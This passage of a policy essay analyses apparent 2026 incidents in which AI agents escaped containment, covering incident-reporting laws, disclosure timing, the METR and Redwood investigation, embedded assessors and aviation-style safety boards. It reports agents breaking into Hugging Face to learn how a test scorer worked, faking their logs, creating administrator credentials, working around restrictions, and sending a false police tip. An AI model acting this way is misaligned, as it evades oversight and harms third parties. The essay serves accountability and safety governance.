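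The New York and Illinois entries come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then notify an appropriate authority for the danger, such as the police.

The state laws have a large gap around stolen models. If a foreign government copied a lab's best model, these laws wouldn't require the lab to tell anyone unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. SB 53's whistleblower section also covers thefts that cause property damage, but its reporting duty doesn't. The EU code covers the copying of weights even if nobody gets hurt, which makes more sense because a warning is most useful before the thief has used the model.

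The state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power has no duty under these laws to report incidents involving it, however dangerous the model is.

California's legislators chose the high threshold deliberately. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York made a similar cut to its penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

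Only large developers face the states' penalties for failing to report. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. By comparison, the blogger thezvi estimated that the computing for OpenAI's initial investigation in July cost $7 million. A European fine could be much larger, up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. A lab that obeys the American laws is probably more worried about the attorney general and press coverage than about the fine.

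### Counting from 20 July and from 5 July

The Hugging Face dates illustrate how much reporting deadlines depend on when the clock starts. The example assumes that every law applied to OpenAI in July 2026 and covered the event, although the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, the EU could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI was not a listed company.

The starting point could be 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, or 5 July, when its responders discovered the administrator-level compromise of an internal service.

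| Deadline | From 20 July | From 5 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 23 July | 8 July |
| Four business days (US securities rule) | 24 July | 9 July |
| Five days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 10 July |
| 15 days (California) | 4 August | 20 July |

OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July. If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, that was two days before the shortest one. Counting from 5 July, the notice missed all four deadlines, California's by only a day. Three of the four would have passed before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

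The right date depends partly on whether the two events are one incident. If the agents' takeover of the internal service was the start of a single incident, the reporting period probably began on 5 July or earlier. If the break-in was separate, OpenAI could reasonably count from 20 July. A 19 July event reported by Axios complicates the count. In a separate test, a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator credential for itself. The SEC's rule treats a series of related events as one incident, but SB 53 doesn't address the question.

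A reporting deadline can also depend on whose knowledge starts the clock. The on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were moving around OpenAI's network, so a 72-hour deadline counted from then would fall on 30 June. A company can't safely argue that only a junior employee knew, because courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer. That argument is even harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the clock can start once the developer has the facts, even if nobody has concluded that they amount to a reportable incident. The SEC's clock starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, but the company may not unreasonably delay that decision.

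A lawyer who first hears of an incident on day 14 has one day to investigate, decide whether it is reportable and write to the state. A 72-hour deadline would have passed 11 days earlier. A lab therefore needs to tell its lawyers about a possible incident before confirming it, and to record when each person learned each fact.

An early report might not have protected Hugging Face. CyberScoop also reports that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. That was a day before the 72-hour deadline. The report would probably have described a compromised service that engineers had already repaired, so a state official would have had little reason to worry. None of the three state laws expressly lets the agency that receives the report stop a test.

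Writing the report might have helped more than sending it, because whoever had to explain what happened could have found the 27 June alert while checking. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recommends that governments ask about earlier similar incidents, among other things. If the form included that question, a developer would have to search its old alerts to answer truthfully.

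### Would the laws have covered the break-in?

Nobody died or was physically injured in the Hugging Face incident, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. That leaves only deception of the developer, and Arnold and Llerena go through its requirements one at a time.

They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions to cheat on a test, but they might simply have used every available means to solve the task. When the article came out in July, it wasn't known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes it much easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI, though it would still matter whether OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor them.

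SB 53's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the exception arguably doesn't apply. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better. Under KQED's reading, a lab could avoid reporting almost anything an agent did by calling the activity a test.

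The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the break-in caused limited financial harm, far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. An attorney general could reply that the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and that these agents did both. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. Coordination on that scale is at least some evidence that a future attack could do more damage.

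Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible but not obviously correct. He also stated it more than two weeks before METR published its findings. A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant for AI companies to report every cybersecurity problem to the state. That is reasonable, but an attack by hundreds of a lab's own agents on another company is not a routine cybersecurity incident.

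A developer has to decide within days whether an incident meets all these requirements. Arnold and Llerena point out that this reverses the proper order, because the government needs a report to find out how serious an incident is. They would require developers to report loss of control and stolen models even when no harm results, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or safety failures.

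The EU code would probably have covered the break-in, since it lists cyberattacks. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could have argued that a research prototype caused most of the damage. But the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which weakens that argument if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe.

The securities rule could have covered a listed lab in the same position. Agents had taken over part of the company's cloud systems, which clearly qualifies as a cybersecurity incident. It is less certain whether the incident was material, but investors would probably want to know about an event that led a lab to restrict its research and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to announce an investigation.

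California can't easily fix its definition of a critical safety incident without a new law. Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law requires an annual review only of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim. But SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have revealed weak monitoring before the agents escaped.

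Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could cover an unreleased prototype before anything goes wrong. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to share assessments, without minimum standards for doing them, gives companies a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones.

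### What labs disclose voluntarily

OpenAI released its account of the break-in in stages. The notice of 21 July, published a day after OpenAI made the link, gave preliminary findings. Executives at other AI companies soon demanded more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the break-in on 23 July because the company was still investigating.

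On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. It clarified that the model it had called "pre-release" was a research prototype it never planned to release. The full technical report followed on 26 August, 37 days after the link.

SB 53 would have required much less disclosure. The required report covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's first notice contained more. Arnold and Llerena's unanswered questions included how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had received, and how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack. A developer could comply with the reporting requirement without answering any of these.

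In September 2026 OpenAI set itself disclosure targets, which press reports give as six and twelve business days. If the days are counted from when the company made the link, the target dates for the Hugging Face incident would have been 28 July and 5 August, and OpenAI's first notice came well before both. If they are counted from 5 July, the dates would have been 13 July, the last day of the break-in, and 21 July. Missing a target carries no legal penalty, and OpenAI has a good deal of control over when it considers an incident discovered.

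By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, before the company set the targets, so they are better evidence that OpenAI was searching its old records than that it can report new incidents on time. The programme still covers many events that no state law would require the company to report.

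On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its model Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

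Anthropic's report collected many cases, which makes it easier to see that working around restrictions was a common pattern. Separate notices can reach the public sooner, but readers may dismiss each one as an isolated oddity. A lab could do both by publishing serious cases as it finds them and reviewing all of them every quarter. Arnold and Llerena similarly favour periodic reports for less urgent events, partly because such reports reduce companies' work.

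In late July, KQED wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not. Meta disclosed one within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Google may have disclosed none that July because its agents had stayed contained, because nobody had searched the logs, or because the company chose not to publish what it found. A lab's rate of published incidents is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

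Voluntary disclosure also leaves out incidents that a company misses or prefers not to mention. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. This may be one reason OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, since a mandatory rule would expose its competitors to the same scrutiny. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, so the company's new position may also be partly a response to a difficult summer.

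### The Medicare portal and the false police tip

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

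These dates could reflect slow detection, slow reporting or both. If OpenAI's staff recognised the breach in June, the company waited more than two months to tell a government about an intrusion into its own system. If they recognised it only in September, OpenAI might have met a target of six business days, but Australia would still have waited just as long. A lab can meet a target that starts at recognition even if it fails to look for breaches, so labs should also publish the time between each incident and its discovery.

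The American state laws would not have helped, because minor effects fall far below their thresholds. The prime minister's reaction suggests that governments want to know about a breach even when it does little damage. This is understandable, because officials responsible for health records need to check what else an intruder might have reached, and they know their own systems better than OpenAI does. They also can't rule out later misuse of the same weakness if they don't know it exists.

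The Philadelphia case began in July, when one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

No detective seems to have wasted time on the tip, but Anthropic could not have relied on a spam filter to catch it. A more convincing message might have led the police to question an innocent person or neglect a real lead. Anthropic could have told the police in one phone call, and they could have deleted the tip in minutes. A call two months later would have been much less useful.

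SB 53 probably would not have required Anthropic to report this either. The tip injured nobody, and a small model may fall below the law's computing threshold. Even a much stricter law would have served Philadelphia badly if it required Anthropic to tell only an emergency agency in California. The affected organisation should hear first, and directly, because it is usually the one that can limit the harm.

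Both delays happened at companies that later disclosed far more than the law required. Even a company willing to publish will report an incident late if nobody checks what its agents did on the open internet until months afterward. A lab that gives agents live internet access could compare their outgoing connections daily with the list of sites they were supposed to use, and contact the owner of any other site that an agent had entered or changed.

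### Early notice and its costs

An early notice can be useful even if it is incomplete or later needs clarifying. After its 21 July notice, OpenAI had to clarify its description of the main model and later found other affected accounts. This partly supports the usual argument for waiting, that early facts are often wrong, but neither change made the notice useless. Hugging Face's 16 July announcement was also useful, even though the company didn't yet know who had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

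Early contact can also make the facts clearer. Willison's blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI recognised the link only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If OpenAI had waited to be certain before calling, it would have delayed the conversation that revealed the link. Even so, Hugging Face heard from OpenAI roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

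The state laws allow for mistakes. A developer can file an amended report when it learns more, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The first notice should therefore be short, identify any guesses, and give a date for the next update. Under the EU code, a company with an unresolved incident updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

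Fast reporting takes time from the people handling the incident, such as an engineer who spends the first evening answering officials' questions instead of shutting down agents. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice when fast reporting would interfere with the response, with a fuller report afterwards. They also think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, could have a later deadline. A later deadline is reasonable for the detailed report but not for the first warning to a victim, since the attack may still be going on.

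Confidentiality is a weaker objection to telling a regulator than to telling the public. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. In California, a lab can submit its report confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The agencies may share reports with other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. A lab could still worry that someone might hack the agency, but the required description is short and doesn't have to explain how an attack worked.

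The secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge whether the laws work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California must publish anonymised, combined figures each year from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois from January 2029. Because there are only a few frontier labs, those figures may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous.

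A public notice could help attackers if it describes a flaw that other organisations haven't fixed. OpenAI handled this fairly well. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, which it had reported to the maker, but it didn't name the product until a week later. The delay gave the maker some time to prepare a fix, while readers still learned that the agents had escaped. The SEC's rule similarly lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response, and delay the filing if the US attorney general determines that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

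A lab should not hide a flaw from the people exposed to it. It can privately tell the software maker and affected customers what to switch off, then publish the details once a fix is available. It should set a latest date for publication at the start, since there will nearly always be some customer who hasn't installed the fix.

Legal risk is the reason for silence that companies are least likely to admit. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, it would likely have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but another victim might be less forgiving. SB 53 offers no leniency to a developer that reports promptly. A lab's lawyers may therefore advise saying as little as possible. Executives who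 want to warn a victim the same day should reach an agreement with them before an incident happens.

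## Investigating an incident and sharing its lessons

The independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in covered what OpenAI's agents did but not what the company's staff did, so it left out much of what directors need to know.

### What an investigation must establish

Investigators should build a timeline of the incident from logs, messages and access records before interviewing anyone, because people who know how an incident ended often misremember how worried they were at the time. For each step in the timeline, they should ask which safeguard should have stopped it and whether that safeguard was missing, switched off or too weak.

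For every warning sign, investigators should also record who received it, when, how they interpreted it and whom they told. A finding that "OpenAI knew" about its agents' message board would be true but wouldn't help anyone fix the problem, because the staff who knew had not told the leaders handling the compromise.

Establishing why nobody acted is much harder than establishing what happened. A log can show that a responder let a test continue, but not that the responder had already dealt with nine false alarms that night. People will admit such things only if they won't lose their jobs for answering honestly. "Human error" is a poor finding, because the next person with the same information and instructions will probably make the same choice.

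Investigators should check each proposed fix against the timeline and say when it would have changed events. Someone should check after six months whether the company made the changes.

METR published its own list of questions on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants to know:

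- which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active
- how the agents' reasoning developed
- whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances
- whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether it appeared suddenly
- whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes

METR wants independent researchers to lead incident investigations, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

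These are good questions about models, but the list, as The Decoder summarises it, doesn't include which employees saw a warning or why they didn't act on it. METR specialises in how AI systems behave, so directors who want those answers would need to hire somebody else, such as a law firm working with an experienced accident investigator.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

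The team agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had published: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. They started with about 80 transcripts, asked for more and soon had about 285. On the second visit, they traced a sample of the agents' messages back to their authors and found that the transcripts they had covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

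By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimated they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The designers of ExploitGym, the hacking test, estimate that agents can't solve 30–40% of its tasks in the intended way.

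Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrects the publication's earlier description of the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

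The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. The investigators searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none of them alerted one. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, and some raised the alarm on the message board instead. Labs could at least give agents a simple way to page a human and train them to use it.

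In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the log show one command while they ran another. The cases the team found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer. But the same technique could mislead a human investigator, so labs need to keep a second set of logs that agents can't reach. The team found this tampering only on its third visit, so the original two-day investigation would have missed it.

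### Limits and terms

The transcripts were so long, often millions of words or word fragments each, that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team didn't catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. In one summary, it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. Another company's model could have given a useful second reading, though OpenAI might have refused to share the transcripts with a competitor.

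The investigators also couldn't run the research prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That precaution was sensible, but made it harder to find out whether the prototype would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could say whether redactions affected their conclusions, and they reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what they noted in the text.

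METR also disclosed that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but investigators with legal powers would probably have written a blunter report.

METR and Redwood said in their public summary that the agreement ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the compromise, the company's investigation or its planned fixes. This excluded open questions about people's actions, such as what the team that saw the message board in May did next, why the on-call staff advised letting the test continue, who approved the restart, and when the SSC first heard of the problem. OpenAI's own technical report is the main source on most of these questions, and METR neither saw it before publication nor checked it.

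OpenAI's control over the terms of the investigation is therefore open to criticism. It ended the investigation period on 13 July, which excluded the next six days, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's computing systems. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pointed out that the public evidence can't rule out that agents kept a hidden presence inside OpenAI or copied their own weights, though he doubts that they did.

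No law required OpenAI to give outside investigators access, yet it extended their access twice, raised their computing limits tenfold and let them publish unflattering findings. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. The extra access helped the investigators better answer the same seven questions, but none of those questions was about staff decisions. The SSC could commission an outside review of those decisions and would be in a stronger position than METR to insist on answers.

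### Embedded assessors

METR had to negotiate access after the break-in, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. But OpenAI's own staff saw the warning signs and didn't stop the agents, so assessors also need a way to make someone act.

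Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

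Evaluators with a right to publish may still be unable to show the public much of their evidence. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review entirely, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that it redacted nothing. That review was based only on the company's internal risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. When evaluators have deeper access, a company has more to hide from competitors, so the public may have to take more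 of the evaluators' conclusions on trust.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In September Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

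| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people; Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | No company veto | Two public reports | A public report, with nothing on internal-only models |
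| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

METR's role at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can choose its own priorities within that run and see the monitoring records. An assessor with those records could well notice something like the May message board. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

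### Could an assessor warn the board?

Suppose an OpenAI engineer sees agents leaving each other notes, thinks managers are ignoring it and approaches someone from Apollo. Unless OpenAI has pre-approved the engineer, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would therefore learn of the tip almost at once, which the engineer may have been trying to avoid.

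Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The assessors can't access OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might have seen staff discussing the problem. Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI until the company dismissed him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI told NPR that this type of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

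Transluce has a better route to directors. The SSC will receive its complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can contact the committee directly if talking to OpenAI's staff and executives doesn't settle a dispute. Under the terms, this route is for disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions, so it is unclear whether Transluce could use it to report an incident. Transluce might also never hear of an incident, because it has only six weeks on site and is there to study OpenAI's alignment tests.

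METR's team at Anthropic is more likely to hear about an incident, because its access is broader. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a pledge by Dario Amodei that lists reporting incidents among the evaluators' duties but doesn't specify who would receive the reports. Anthropic could fix this by naming a director for METR to contact and promising that management won't see the message first.

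Gyges thinks METR can't be a real check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers. Gyges is right about authority, and the social ties, which METR has disclosed, are a fair concern. But Gyges underrates what an outsider can do by publishing. If Anthropic ended METR's access soon after an incident, directors and reporters would want to know why.

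Assessors also face pressure to delay bad news. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles ask them to allow time for fixes before publishing their findings. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it shouldn't delay a report to the board, whose members need to know about the flaw while the company is still fixing it.

### How aviation investigates accidents

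Aviation accident investigations are more independent. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents separately from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and may itself have made mistakes. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses. It determines the probable cause of an accident but doesn't decide who is legally liable, and US law bars its conclusions from lawsuits for damages.

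Airlines and aircraft makers supply experts to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigations because they know the equipment best, much as OpenAI's researchers explained their data to METR. But the NTSB decides what to investigate and writes the report. It routinely examines what pilots, controllers and managers knew, while METR's agreement didn't cover what people knew. The NTSB can't order changes, but the US transport department must respond within 90 days to the recommendations it receives.

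Aviation also learns from near misses, partly because of an accident that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

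The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the following year. In its Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA generally won't penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

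### What the reporting achieved

The system has received more than two million reports, but nobody knows how many lives it has saved. US airline travel became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also adopted better engines, flight simulators and equipment that warns crews of high ground. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government and industry experts, used accident and incident data to choose safety measures. It credits this work with helping to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. That is encouraging, although the group was assessing its own programme and can't cleanly separate the programme's effect from other changes.

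Someone with enough authority has to act on the patterns in incident reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and commercial aircraft there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The records existed, but nobody with enough authority had acted on them. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem on a much smaller scale in summer 2026.

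### What AI labs have and lack

| Condition | Aviation | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | The FAA generally waives penalties for prompt reports of honest mistakes | Whistleblower laws protect some reports; no general protection for admitting a mistake |
| Neutral recipient | NASA | No established equivalent; METR and others have access only by agreement |
| Power to get evidence | The NTSB can subpoena it | Outside assessors rely on the lab's permission |
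| Shared technology | Many airlines fly the same aircraft | Models are separate and secret, but labs use similar training methods, tests and software |

Legal protection may be the hardest to copy. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report somebody else's wrongdoing, but the most useful witness to an incident is often the person who misread an alert. A lab could promise not to discipline staff who promptly report their own honest mistakes, but that wouldn't stop a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer from using the report. Wider protection would need legislation. That legislation should cover only mistakes, since excusing a lab for ignoring repeated warnings would remove a reason to act on them.

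The labs have more technology in common than their secrecy suggests. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us", according to Platformer. OpenAI could have warned other labs early, in May 2026, to check whether their agents were leaving notes in shared software services. The warning would have revealed almost nothing about how OpenAI trains its models.

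Competition is a bigger obstacle to sharing incident reports for AI labs than for airlines, because a full account of an agent's behaviour can reveal training methods, while a pilot's report of a confusing runway approach rarely contains anything useful to a rival. A neutral organisation could keep the full account and send other labs only the practical lesson.

### Proposals for a shared body

METR proposes that each company systematically log incidents and open the worst ones to a deeper, independent investigation. This could begin without a new law, but each company would decide what counts as serious. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2024, proposed combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Mandatory reports would cover serious harm, while voluntary ones could include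 near misses that no legal definition covers.

The industry already has one channel for sharing lessons, the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In 2025, members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. Engineers can speak more freely there than in public. But the companies fund and govern the forum, so it isn't a neutral place to report that one of them ignored a warning.

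The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats. Similar centres already help banks and power companies warn each other about hackers. The centre would suit reports of stolen passwords or software flaws, but the plan intended it for threats to critical infrastructure, not for how labs handle their own staff's concerns.

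The United States has already tried an accident board for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022. Its members, who were officials and industry experts, examined major incidents. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented hackers linked to China from breaching its e-mail service, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. During the review, Microsoft corrected a public explanation of the breach that it had left in place for months. An investigation of this kind could answer the questions about people that METR's agreement excluded.

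But that board had no subpoena power and no protection from the government of the day. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone companies. An AI version would need subpoena power and protection from the government written into law, along with rules to keep members from investigating their employers' competitors.

A near-miss reporting system would be cheaper and could start sooner, with a university or government laboratory receiving the reports. It couldn't promise labs the anonymity that pilots get. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft, but only a few companies run thousands of hacking agents at once, so readers would often guess which one had sent a report. The system should therefore focus on hiding the employee's identity, and labs would have to accept that readers may recognise the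 company.
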